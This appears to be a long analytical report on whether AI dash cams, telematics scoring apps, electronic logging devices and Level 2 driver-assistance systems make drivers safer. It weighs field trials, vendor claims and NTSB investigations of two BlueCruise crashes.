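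Tests of AI cameras have often addressed the easier question of whether the device works. For *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2023), Virginia Tech tested whether units from Motive, Samsara and Lytx detected unsafe behavior and alerted the driver, and asked 188 commercial drivers for their views on the systems. For *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing*, researchers tested a Nauto unit on a track with an inflatable car and a pedestrian dummy with moving limbs. In the shared-vigilance model, such tests help estimate how many hazards the AI misses, but not whether drivers start to miss more hazards after a year with the camera.

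### The vendor's 73%

Samsara reports a far bigger gain than any of these trials would suggest. Menzies's *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* describes the company's analysis of 2,600 fleets, in which crashes fell by 73% over 30 months where fleets used dual-facing AI cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching. Among fleets with more than 175 vehicles, phone use fell by 85% in the first six months and by 96% over the whole period, while harsh events, such as hard braking, fell by 49% and 69% respectively.

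Crash counts are a better measure than harsh events or phone use because they also reflect any other changes in how people drive, including any way the cameras made them bolder. But nobody can tell how much of the 73% the cameras caused.

Fleets choose whether to buy the system, and a fleet that pays for cameras and coaching has usually decided to take safety more seriously. Samsara's head of insights, Kelly Soderlund, told Menzies that larger fleets gained the most because they have more resources and are better at standardization and enforcement. Her explanation is sensible, and it means that management produced part of the result. Samsara's finding that dual-facing cameras cut crashes more than twice as much as forward-facing ones has the same problem, because managers who persuade drivers to accept a camera pointed at their faces probably differ in other ways from managers who do not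 try.

Fleets may also buy cameras after an unusually bad year. Suppose a fleet averages 10 crashes a year over the long run but has 15 in one year by chance. If it then installs cameras that have no effect, it can still expect about 10 crashes the next year, a drop of a third. This effect, called regression to the mean, is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 73% across thousands of fleets, but it could account for a good part of the early improvement.

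Over the 30 months, the fleets also improved their federal safety scores, including by 83% on the measure for drugs and alcohol and 57% on compliance with limits on working hours. Dashcams don't test for drugs or alcohol, so these improvements suggest that managers were also hiring differently, enforcing more rules or letting risky drivers go. Replacing a dangerous driver makes a fleet safer even if no individual driver becomes more careful.

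A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, and the fleet that Pradhan and colleagues studied gives an idea of how much. The fleet introduced its cameras in phases, so 114 drivers had cameras but no feedback while another 116 received both the blinking light and coaching. Neither group received feedback in the first four weeks.

| Group | Events per 1,000 miles, first 4 weeks | Events per 1,000 miles, later 30 weeks | Change |
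|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and coaching | 0.919 | 0.276 | −70% |
| No feedback | 0.743 | 0.514 | −31% |

The event rate fell by 70% among coached drivers and by 31% among drivers without feedback. If the coached drivers' rate would also have fallen by 31% without the feedback and coaching, these cut it by about 57%. A vendor with data only from the coached drivers could have advertised the full 70%. The 57% reduction is still large, though the coached drivers started with more events and so had more room to improve. The drivers without feedback may also have been reacting to the camera itself, in which case the comparison leaves out some of the benefit of monitoring. If the fleets in Samsara's analysis would also have improved by 31% without the product, the improvement due to the product would be about 61% rather than 73%. Without it, those fleets could have improved by less than 31% or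 by much more.

Independent estimates are lower. Virginia Tech's calculator for fleet managers, described in Claims Journal, assumes that video monitoring prevents between 20% and 52% of large-truck crashes involving driver error. Those figures are expert judgments, so they are far from final, but they suggest that 73% is too high to plan on.

### Driving outside the coached behaviors

None of this rules out drivers putting down their phones and then following the next vehicle more closely. Testing for that requires measures that the coaching system does not control. Bell and colleagues' coding scheme included following distance, mirror checks and scanning of the road ahead, but reviewers could code these only on recorded clips. In-cab units of this kind save a clip when something passes a threshold, so a driver who tailgates smoothly for an hour might never trigger one. Situational awareness,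 the category that covered following and scanning, made up only 0.9% of the coded behaviors.

A small Virginia Tech trial for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US truck safety, came closer to a proper test. FMCSA's *Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition System on the Highways* (2016) analyzed 17 drivers from one fleet over about 1.2 million miles. The coaching device, which had no camera, gave a spoken warning when the truck went 5 mph or more over the limit or the driver's belt was unfastened, and it logged a violation if the driver didn't correct the problem within 15 seconds. The device stayed silent for two months and then gave feedback for up to four. Throughout, a separate recorder with cameras let the researchers look for dangerous events that the device didn't coach drivers about.

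Speeding violations fell by about half, from 29.0 to 14.7 per 1,000 miles, and seat belt violations fell from 11.1 to 3.4. The overall rate of safety-critical events fell only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.6 per 10,000 miles, though the mix of events changed more.

| Safety-critical event | Before feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3 | 4 |
| Near-crash | 24 | 20 |
| Less severe conflict | 39 | 55 |
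| Avoidable curb strike | 11 | 29 |
| Unavoidable curb strike | 21 | 20 |
| Unintentional lane deviation | 55 | 30 |

The drivers covered about 9% more miles with feedback. Per mile, they had roughly 29% more of the less severe conflicts and more than twice as many avoidable curb strikes, but half as many unintentional lane deviations. With 17 drivers and so few events of each type, chance could have produced much of the rise in conflicts, which might suggest compensation, or much of the drop in lane deviations, which might suggest a broader improvement. The average rate of at-fault events, excluding curb strikes, fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per 10,000 miles, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

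The flat overall rate also doesn't mean that drivers offset the gain by taking more risks. Seat belts don't prevent crashes, and about 85% of the belt violations the researchers sampled happened in parking lots, so the expected gain in Evans's formula might be close to zero for belts and modest for speeding.

The speeding figures may overstate the device's benefit. The device allowed 15 seconds before logging a violation, so a driver could speed as often as before, wait for the voice warning and then slow down. Violations would fall even though the driver was relying on the device instead of watching the speedometer, which is a form of overreliance. Recording every second above the limit, including those before the warning, would reveal this. The researchers did check video for one kind of evasion, latching the seat belt and then sitting on it. In 449 sampled moments without a violation,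 they found only 33 loose shoulder belts and no outright cheating.

The improvement in speeding also faded. The average rate fell to a low of 11.3 violations per 1,000 miles in weeks 7 and 8, then climbed to 22.6 by weeks 17 and 18. FMCSA describes this as a return to near the starting level and links it to managers who had stopped coaching regularly. But only seven drivers supplied data for those last weeks, and they had averaged 31.3 before the feedback began. Their final rate was still about 28% lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The voice warnings continued throughout, which fits the NIOSH finding that alerts are more effective when a supervisor follows up.

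An older trial of collision and lane-departure warnings in trucks measured more of what a test for compensation needs. Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Heavy-Truck Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*, followed 18 drivers for 600,000 miles, with the warnings off for two months and on for eight. They compared average speed, following distance, lane changes and lane keeping in the two periods, and reported better lane keeping and more use of turn signals with the warnings on. They also used video to check whether drivers were distracted by another task or looking away from the road. But they reported those results as shares of the moments that set off an alert, so they would miss a driver who looked up less often on a quiet highway and met no hazard.

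## Do drivers ease off or shift their risks when they are scored?

Car insurers offer ordinary drivers a lighter version of the monitoring that truck fleets use. A phone app records speeding, hard braking and similar behavior for three to six months and shows drivers their scores. The insurer then bases the price of the next policy partly on the result. By 2023, nearly one in five US drivers had enrolled in such a program, according to *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025). A score gives drivers no added protection that would let them drive faster at the same risk, but they might still become less careful after seeing their scores, or shift their risks to behavior the app doesn't measure.

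### Driving after a look at the score

Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine (2021), in *Does Immediate Feedback Make You Not Try as Hard?*, found evidence that drivers ease off. They used data from an insurance app that measured harsh braking, speeding and steep acceleration and let drivers open detailed feedback soon after a trip. Drivers who had reviewed the feedback performed 14.9% worse on average than drivers who had not. Projecting from driving performance rather than counting accidents, the team estimated that this would shorten the time between a driver's accidents by 6.9%, or about a year.

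Drivers chose whether to look at their feedback, which complicates the comparison. Someone who checks the app while rushing out of the door may drive badly because of the rush. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes how likely people are to look but doesn't otherwise affect how they drive. For example, if a software fault hid the feedback for a week, any change in driving that week would probably come from the missing feedback, because the fault had nothing to do with anyone's hurry. The estimate is reliable only if the instrument affects driving in no other way, which data can never fully confirm.

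The effect also depended on what drivers saw. Drivers who saw a very sharp drop in their performance drove better for a short time, but such drops made up only 3% of cases. Those just short of the threshold for an insurance incentive also tried harder. In the Foster School of Business's *When Feedback Backfires*, Shunko explains that people tend to overestimate their ability and ignore criticism. She says a distant target can make them give up, and a score well above the target can make them complacent. She adds that the overall harm is short-lived.

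Shunko uses "complacent" in the everyday sense of being satisfied with oneself, not to mean automation complacency. Easing off is closer to risk compensation. A driver who takes a good score as proof of skill may feel safe enough to speed, although the app has not made the car safer.

Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, since a more ordinary trip usually follows a very good or very bad one. Comparing drivers who looked with drivers who didn't should remove this effect, as long as their previous trips went about equally well.

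### What drivers compare their score with

Presenting the score differently may keep drivers from easing off. In *Nudging Drivers to Safety*, Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized experiment with users of an app in India. The app scored each trip from 0 to 100 in steps of 20 and sent the driver the score within seconds. For nearly three months, three groups also received a message every third morning that compared a recent score with their personal best, personal average or previous trip. It urged them to beat that mark or, if they already had, to keep progressing. A control group received neutral messages, such as thanks for joining. Nobody earned money for driving well. The main analysis covered 529 drivers and about 105,000 trips.

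| Comparison in the message | Average score before | Average score after | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 76.1 | 73.8 | – |
| Previous trip | 77.7 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| Personal average | 78.1 | 80.8 | +4.4 |
| Personal best | 79.1 | 81.2 | +4.6 |

The personal-average and personal-best messages raised scores by about 18% of a standard deviation and made driving more consistent. The researchers' industry partner estimated that this would add about 1.8 years to the time between accidents. The previous-trip message had no effect, probably because a single trip's score depends so much on traffic and luck that the target kept changing. The personal-average message had a clear effect only on drivers whose average was fairly stable. The journal version, *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2022), added an online experiment on a task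 other than driving, in which the messages worked by changing how much effort people made.

The success of the personal-best message is a little surprising. Trips averaged nearly 80 points, so most regular drivers had probably scored the maximum of 100 at least once, and the app then set them a target they could not beat. Regular reminders of their best driving seem to have been enough. The personal-average message worked just as well overall, though Shunko had expected it to be less effective. Among poor drivers who checked their scores often, it added 5.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the personal best. Good drivers who seldom checked gained 2.9 points from the personal best and 1.2 from the personal average.

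All four groups received a score after every trip, so the experiment compared ways of presenting a score but didn't test whether scoring helps. The control group's average fell by 2.3 points while its drivers were receiving scores. They may have been easing off, but the change of season or the app no longer being new to them could also explain the fall.

### Trials that randomized the feedback

Ebert and colleagues tested whether a scoring program helps. They recruited drivers across the US through social media and recorded everyone's driving for six weeks without feedback. They then randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to 12 weeks of either monitoring alone or monitoring with one of three feedback programs. Each program sent weekly scores and safety tips by text message and paid up to $100 at the end, depending on how safely the person had driven. One program covered all four measured behaviors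 together, as insurers' programs usually do. Another assigned drivers one behavior at a time to work on, and the third let them choose that behavior themselves. Monitoring continued for six weeks after the feedback stopped.

| Behavior | Monitoring only, weeks 1–12 | Feedback programs, weeks 1–12 | Monitoring only, follow-up | Feedback programs, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.0–2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.1 |
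| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.7–8.2 | 9.2 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 8.6–9.7 | 11.8 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The three programs worked about equally well. Compared with monitoring alone, they cut speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%.

Phone use didn't change, probably because the app scored it too leniently. At the start, drivers held a phone for 6.3% of their driving time but received an average phone score of 93 out of 100. They sped for 4.0% of the time and received an average speed score of 71. Drivers who saw those scores would probably work on their speed first, and only 24% said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week. In a Penn Medicine news release, Ebert suggested that the average phone score should have been a C.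 Drivers can change the habit, since earlier trials with insurance customers reduced phone use when the feedback and rewards focused on it.

The phone result is also a modest test of whether drivers shift their risks. Drivers who had slowed down and were ignoring their phone score could have used the phone more to make up for the longer drive. The trial detected no such increase. But phone use still counted toward their payment, so they might behave differently with a risk that no app measures.

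A smaller trial found less improvement. In *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour*, Stevenson and colleagues (2021) followed 174 drivers for 28 weeks. One group received weekly feedback, another received the same feedback and lost money for risky driving above a threshold, and a control group received neither. Neither feedback group improved significantly on speeding, hard acceleration or hard braking. Only the group that could lose money improved significantly on a combined driving score, by 2.6 points out of 100.

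The trial had so few drivers that it could easily have missed changes as small as those in the larger trial. Still, it raises the possibility that feedback works only when drivers can also earn money. Ebert and colleagues couldn't test this, because everyone who received their feedback could also earn money. The Indian drivers improved without payment for performance, which suggests that money isn't always necessary.

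Neither trial was large enough to measure crashes. In Ebert and colleagues' exit survey, between 4.8% and 5.9% of respondents in each group reported a crash, with no sign that feedback helped. Drivers' own impressions may be unreliable. In the same survey, 53% of the group that received no feedback agreed that the program had made them safer, but their average safety score was 76.2 both before and during the 12 weeks.

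The improvements in driving mostly lasted through the follow-up. Some differences in individual behaviors were no longer statistically significant, but the averages had hardly changed. Drivers in the standard program braked hard 7.8 times per 100 miles during it and 7.5 times afterwards. However, they had agreed to keep the app running and were paid $5 a week to do so. The follow-up therefore tested what happens when feedback and bonuses stop but monitoring continues.

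Ebert and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance records by Jin and Vasserman, who found that customers' risky driving fell substantially over the monitoring period but that their crash claims rose once it ended. Those customers still made fewer claims than people who had never joined, but safer drivers are more likely to volunteer for monitoring.

### How scoring can help when looking at a score hurts

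These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ebert and colleagues compared people in a feedback program with people who received no feedback, whereas Choudhary, Shunko and Netessine compared app users who had looked at their detailed feedback with those who hadn't. A program can improve everyone's driving even if each look at the feedback causes a brief relapse.

In the Indian data, drivers scored about 1.9 points lower on a trip when they had opened the app's dashboard beforehand, but they opened it before only about 15% of trips. Averaged over all trips, the loss was about 0.3 points, compared with a gain of about 4.5 from the better messages. Even a 14.9% drop would average about 2% if drivers looked that seldom. The 1.9 points may overstate the harm from looking, because drivers chose when to look and the analysis adjusted only for factors such as distance and time of day.

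The feedback also differed. Ebert and colleagues sent weekly running averages, which change slowly, much like the personal average in India. The insurance app gave feedback soon after each trip, and a driver can easily read too much into one good trip.

Incentives may explain some of the rest. If a discount depends on reaching a threshold, a driver who is comfortably past it gets no extra discount for driving more carefully. In the US trial, drivers who received feedback scored about three points higher than the control group and earned $2.67 more than that group would have earned. The bonus therefore seems to have risen by about a dollar per point, with no threshold above which drivers could relax.

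Ebert and colleagues also found that drivers who opened their weekly dashboard more often improved more, the opposite of the insurance-app result. But keen drivers probably look more and try harder, a bias that the instrumental variables in the insurance-app study are meant to remove. The randomized comparisons are stronger evidence on whether to score drivers at all, because they don't depend on who chose to look. The insurance-app study is a good reason to be wary of instant scores for single trips.

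### Electronic logs and faster driving

Studies of scoring apps are poorly suited to detecting whether drivers shift their risks to unscored behavior, because they measure little beyond what goes into the score. The Indian score, for example, covered maneuvers, speeding, time of day and distance, but not phone use. A device that doesn't coach anyone provides better evidence.

Since December 2017 the US government has required nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours on an electronic logging device, which is harder to manipulate than a paper logbook. The rule was meant to reduce crashes caused by fatigue, and the Department of Transportation had forecast 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) examined whether drivers had shifted from breaking the hours rules to breaking other rules.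 They compared small carriers with a few large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* gives the changes by carrier size. Its violation and crash figures compare roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018 and are not adjusted for other trends.

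| Carrier | Intentional hours violations | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | From 10.6% to 6.0% of inspections | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Down | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Almost unchanged | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, not significant |

The pattern fits displacement well. The carriers that had to change their hours the most also had the largest rise in speeding, close following and other unsafe driving. However, the published estimate for unsafe driving is smaller than the raw change. Walton College, the University of Arkansas business school, reports that single-truck carriers had 26% more unsafe-driving violations and 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate. Crashes at small carriers didn't fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen.

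Drivers had a financial reason to speed up. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* explains that most long-distance truckers earn by the mile and that the rules allow them 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window. A driver who used to drive for 12 hours at 60 mph and write down 11 covered 720 miles, and with an honest log now has to average more than 65 mph to earn the same. Balthrop told Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that a device "telling you that you have 20 minutes left" gives drivers a reason to rush. Small carriers have less time to spare because they often have to wait while customers load and unload their trucks, whereas large carriers can leave spare trailers with customers and drive on.

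The mandate made it harder for drivers to earn more by working longer, but they could still earn more by going faster. Speeding up for that reason doesn't require them to feel safer, so it isn't risk compensation.

The extra speeding is a less certain explanation for the missing safety gain. Critics said the study should have counted fatigue-related crashes, which the mandate was meant to prevent. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to measure and that violations are a less noisy measure of how people drive. The government's forecast may also have been too high. Walton College notes that research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck accidents. If longer rest prevents few crashes, the expected gain in Evans's formula was already small, and a flat crash count doesn't show that speeding canceled a large benefit.

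The rise in speeding is also disputed. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, said speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after. The two periods cover different seasons, and the "before" period includes over three months of lighter enforcement, so this is a weaker test than comparing the same months in both years.

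But his explanation is consistent with displacement. Carriers often bought telematics along with their logging devices, which let the office see how fast each truck was going. Owner-operators have no office checking their speed. Speeding could therefore have fallen in fleets that monitored it and risen among unmonitored drivers.

The Department of Transportation told Congress in a report that it couldn't separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a new drug and alcohol database, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023, but both figures come from after the mandate, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

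Unlike an AI coach, a logging device records working hours but gives no advice on driving and can't tell whether a driver is tailgating. A camera system that also monitors speed would have made it much harder for the truckers to get away with speeding, their main response. But drivers paid by the mile would face the same pressure under an AI coach. If a coach persuades a driver to slow from 68 mph to 64, the driver loses 40 miles of pay over ten hours, and may try to recover them by following more closely or cutting short a break. The truck coaching trials measured too little outside the coached behaviors to rule this out.

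Newer coaching apps can also leave some risks unmeasured. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (Thompson, Baig and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems, one in the UK and one in Nigeria, that use language models to write feedback for drivers. Unsafe events per distance driven fell in both field studies, though the UK study had no parallel control group. In Nigeria, the team left speeding out of its main outcome measure because reliable data on speed limits were so scarce. If drivers braked and swerved less but went faster, that measure would have recorded only the improvement.

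### What fleet managers have noticed

For *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (2026), Hazarika, Scott and colleagues interviewed 25 managers about truck safety technology and followed up with drivers. They report that drivers may avoid systems they consider intrusive or badly suited to real road conditions, and that constant alerts can make drivers numb to warnings. Drivers may also come to depend on the technology, "gradually ceding cognition to the system", as co-author Marc Scott puts it, and risk losing skills over time. The researchers thought better of video when managers used it for coaching, because it ended arguments about what had happened.

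Avoidance and overreliance call for different responses. A driver who avoids the system may still be watching the road carefully, but the fleet's data become incomplete. More surveillance might detect this avoidance. It would do little about overreliance, because an overreliant driver can have excellent data until the system misses something.

Interviews can show that managers recognize these problems, but not how common they are, and managers may not notice overreliance until something goes wrong. When the fleets in the Virginia Tech study switched off their coaching systems, risky events stayed low, which is evidence against strong dependence on feedback, at least over a few months. But Hazarika and colleagues asked about automation as well as monitoring, and drivers can depend much more on a truck that brakes or steers for them than on a weekly score.

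## What do drivers do with the attention that partial automation frees?

A scoring app leaves all the driving to the driver, but a Level 2 system takes over steering, accelerating and braking, the tasks that normally keep a driver looking at the road. Studies that followed drivers for a month largely support the prediction, based on Hedlund's conditions, that attention would fall as drivers came to trust the system.

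A typical Level 2 system combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver still has to watch for hazards, notice when the automation fails and take over immediately. On a quiet highway, this means long periods of watching with almost nothing to do.

Drivers can't easily guess the limits of a system such as BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that above 65 mph, the cruise control in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual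 does not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can react to stopped vehicles at any speed, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems to do so reliably at highway speed in the dark.

In the shared-vigilance model, a stopped car on a fast road at night therefore belongs largely to *q*, the hazards the AI cannot detect, and only the driver is likely to catch it. Drivers of other makes have similar gaps in their knowledge. The UK Department for Transport's evidence review *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) cites a survey of over 700 people in which only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night.

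### Checking the hands or the eyes

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from something it can measure, such as the small turning forces that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If a torque sensor detects no such force for long enough (15 seconds in BlueCruise's hands-required mode), the car shows a reminder.

Hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention, because a driver can rest one hand there and read a phone in the other. A steering-wheel sensor can also miss a light grip. In 2016, a Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of a trip that ended in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. NTSB reports that the car detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

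A camera gives more direct evidence because it tracks the driver's head and eyes. BlueCruise uses one in both of its modes and relies on it alone when driving hands-free. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car warns them. If they still don't look up, the car adds more insistent sounds and vibration, and finally brakes.

In the cars the NTSB investigated, looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second countdown to a warning. In theory, a driver could look elsewhere about 96% of the time without getting a warning.

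### A month with the system

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month with the system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS calculated these figures after finding errors in its video coding and recoding all the S90 footage. The 17-fold rise is probably so large because drivers seldom let go of the wheel at first.

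A larger Volvo study followed 29 drivers for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often on highways with Pilot Assist on than off, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

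| Group | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Higher in the second half of the month than in the first |
| 2 | New lane centering | Higher in the second half of the month than in the first |
| 3 | New lane centering and attention reminders | About equal in both halves, and above 30% of the time throughout |

The table does not reliably show whether the new reminders stopped distraction from growing, or whether the high level of distraction means they failed, because recruitment had also changed. The third group included only people who drove a lot on highways, and these drivers may have become comfortable with the system within days.

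The drivers also decided when to turn Pilot Assist on. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on first. In that case the system didn't cause the distraction, although it may have made the driver more willing to eat at 65 mph. This affects the comparison between driving with and without the system more than it affects the growth in distraction over the month.

A separate study lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only with a torque sensor. If it didn't detect the driver's hands, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, the alarms escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

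In an IIHS study, drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The average reminder also became about half a second shorter after the first week.

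The drivers had learned to keep alerts from escalating without watching the road more. The researchers studied what drivers were doing during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. As the weeks passed, drivers spent more of this time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had stopped. A carmaker that tracked only escalations would have mistaken their fall for a large improvement in attention. The count of speeding violations in FMCSA's truck trial had a similar weakness.

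The exact percentages are uncertain. One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a few people could have strongly influenced the trend in escalations. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so part of the rise in reminders could reflect a looser grip. Observations of drivers' eyes and hands are better evidence that attention fell.

IIHS is also cautious about what the change means for safety. Longer lapses of attention are more dangerous than shorter ones, so frequent reminders may help by shortening lapses. But if lapses become frequent enough, the brief periods of attention between them may be of little use.

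### Mixed findings on engagement and workload

The Department for Transport's review covers 59 studies, about half of them on real roads. Overall, drivers in these studies paid less attention with a Level 2 system on than when driving manually. They were less aware of what was happening around them and more likely to do something else. In one study that followed drivers for 20 months, those with experience of partial automation were nearly twice as likely to do another task with the system on as when driving manually. Less experienced drivers tended to do so less.

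A study of Tesla owners found that they kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. On a Swedish motorway, partial automation made drivers sleepier at night but had little or no effect on sleepiness during the day. This suggests that partial automation can worsen fatigue in people who are already tired, such as truck drivers on a night shift.

Studies conflict on whether drivers become less engaged, or less involved in driving and monitoring, when they use partial automation. Several on-road studies, some of which used brain recordings as well as questionnaires, found that drivers were as engaged when using the system as without it. Other studies, based on drivers' own reports, found less engagement. The Department for Transport points out that all the studies that found no difference tested people new to the automation on real roads. Novelty and the risk of a real crash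 could both have kept them alert. Both sets of findings are compatible if engagement falls mainly as drivers gain experience, which fits the month-long studies.

The evidence on workload, the effort that driving takes, is also mixed. Most studies found little or no difference, but some found that automation reduced workload and others found an increase. Both effects are plausible, since the driver does less steering but has to monitor the automation as well as the road. Drivers may not be able to tell which effect is stronger. In an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, people with experience of automation thought it lowered their workload, while objective measures suggested that it had increased.

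Many of the 59 studies had small samples and observed a single drive, often with a researcher present and instructions on how to use the system. They are therefore poorly suited to detecting habits that take weeks to form. Where these short experiments found no change, longer studies are a better guide to how owners will behave. Only one of the 59 studies was from the UK.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

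In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mach-Es hit stationary cars within nine days of each other while using BlueCruise in hands-free mode. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions. The NTSB recovered enough data from the cars to reconstruct what each driver had been doing.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
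| Longest possible clear view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitor's verdict on the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Ford driver's alcohol level | No signs of intoxication | Estimated at 0.14–0.19 g/dL |

The San Antonio driver was heading home to Houston in a Ford at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. A driver ahead of the Ford saw the Honda in time and changed lanes, but the Ford hit it at almost constant speed, killing the Honda's driver.

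The camera recorded where the Ford driver looked during the last five seconds. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices. Each look at the road restarted the distraction timer, so the system gave no warning. It had warned him twice in the preceding 25 seconds, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. His eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

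Glances as short as his can be enough to spot a hazard, but mainly when people expect one. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could detect most of the hazards from less than half a second of video. When only 1% of the clips contained one, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on an open highway at night has little reason to expect a stopped car, and even less if the automation has handled everything so far.

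The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and his conversation with Ford showed that he understood the system. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted by the screen and relied too heavily on the automation. Yet he told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road. That may be self-serving, but he may also have believed it, since he had kept looking up.

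Alcohol may have played a part here too, though not through the Ford driver. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, which might explain why he had stopped there.

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a car swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford behind it then ran into the Elantra, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

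The camera data show the 23-year-old Ford driver looking straight ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. But a still image from three seconds into that period shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, and whenever he looked at a phone held there, the monitor recorded him as looking through the windshield. The monitor detected which way a driver was looking, but not whether something was blocking the view.

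Alcohol and speed make this crash harder to attribute to automation. The driver's estimated alcohol level was roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08 g/dL, and cannabis may have impaired her further. A driver that drunk could easily have missed the stopped cars even if she had been steering herself. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about five, though the car that swerved may have blocked her view for some of that time. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the danger and at least start to avoid it.

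BlueCruise allowed the speeding but doesn't seem to have prompted it. Nearly two minutes before the crash, the car was already doing about 77 mph and BlueCruise was not engaged. After the driver turned it on, the speed dropped to about 71 mph. Ford offers a version of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but BlueCruise doesn't require it, and the NTSB inferred that this feature was off. Even if it had been on, its settings would have let her drive at up to 65 mph.

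The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require driver monitors in all new Level 2 cars. These monitors would have to add up short glances away from the road, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same line of sight, and warn drivers soon enough to limit how long they look away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and allow less speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds, and repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers.

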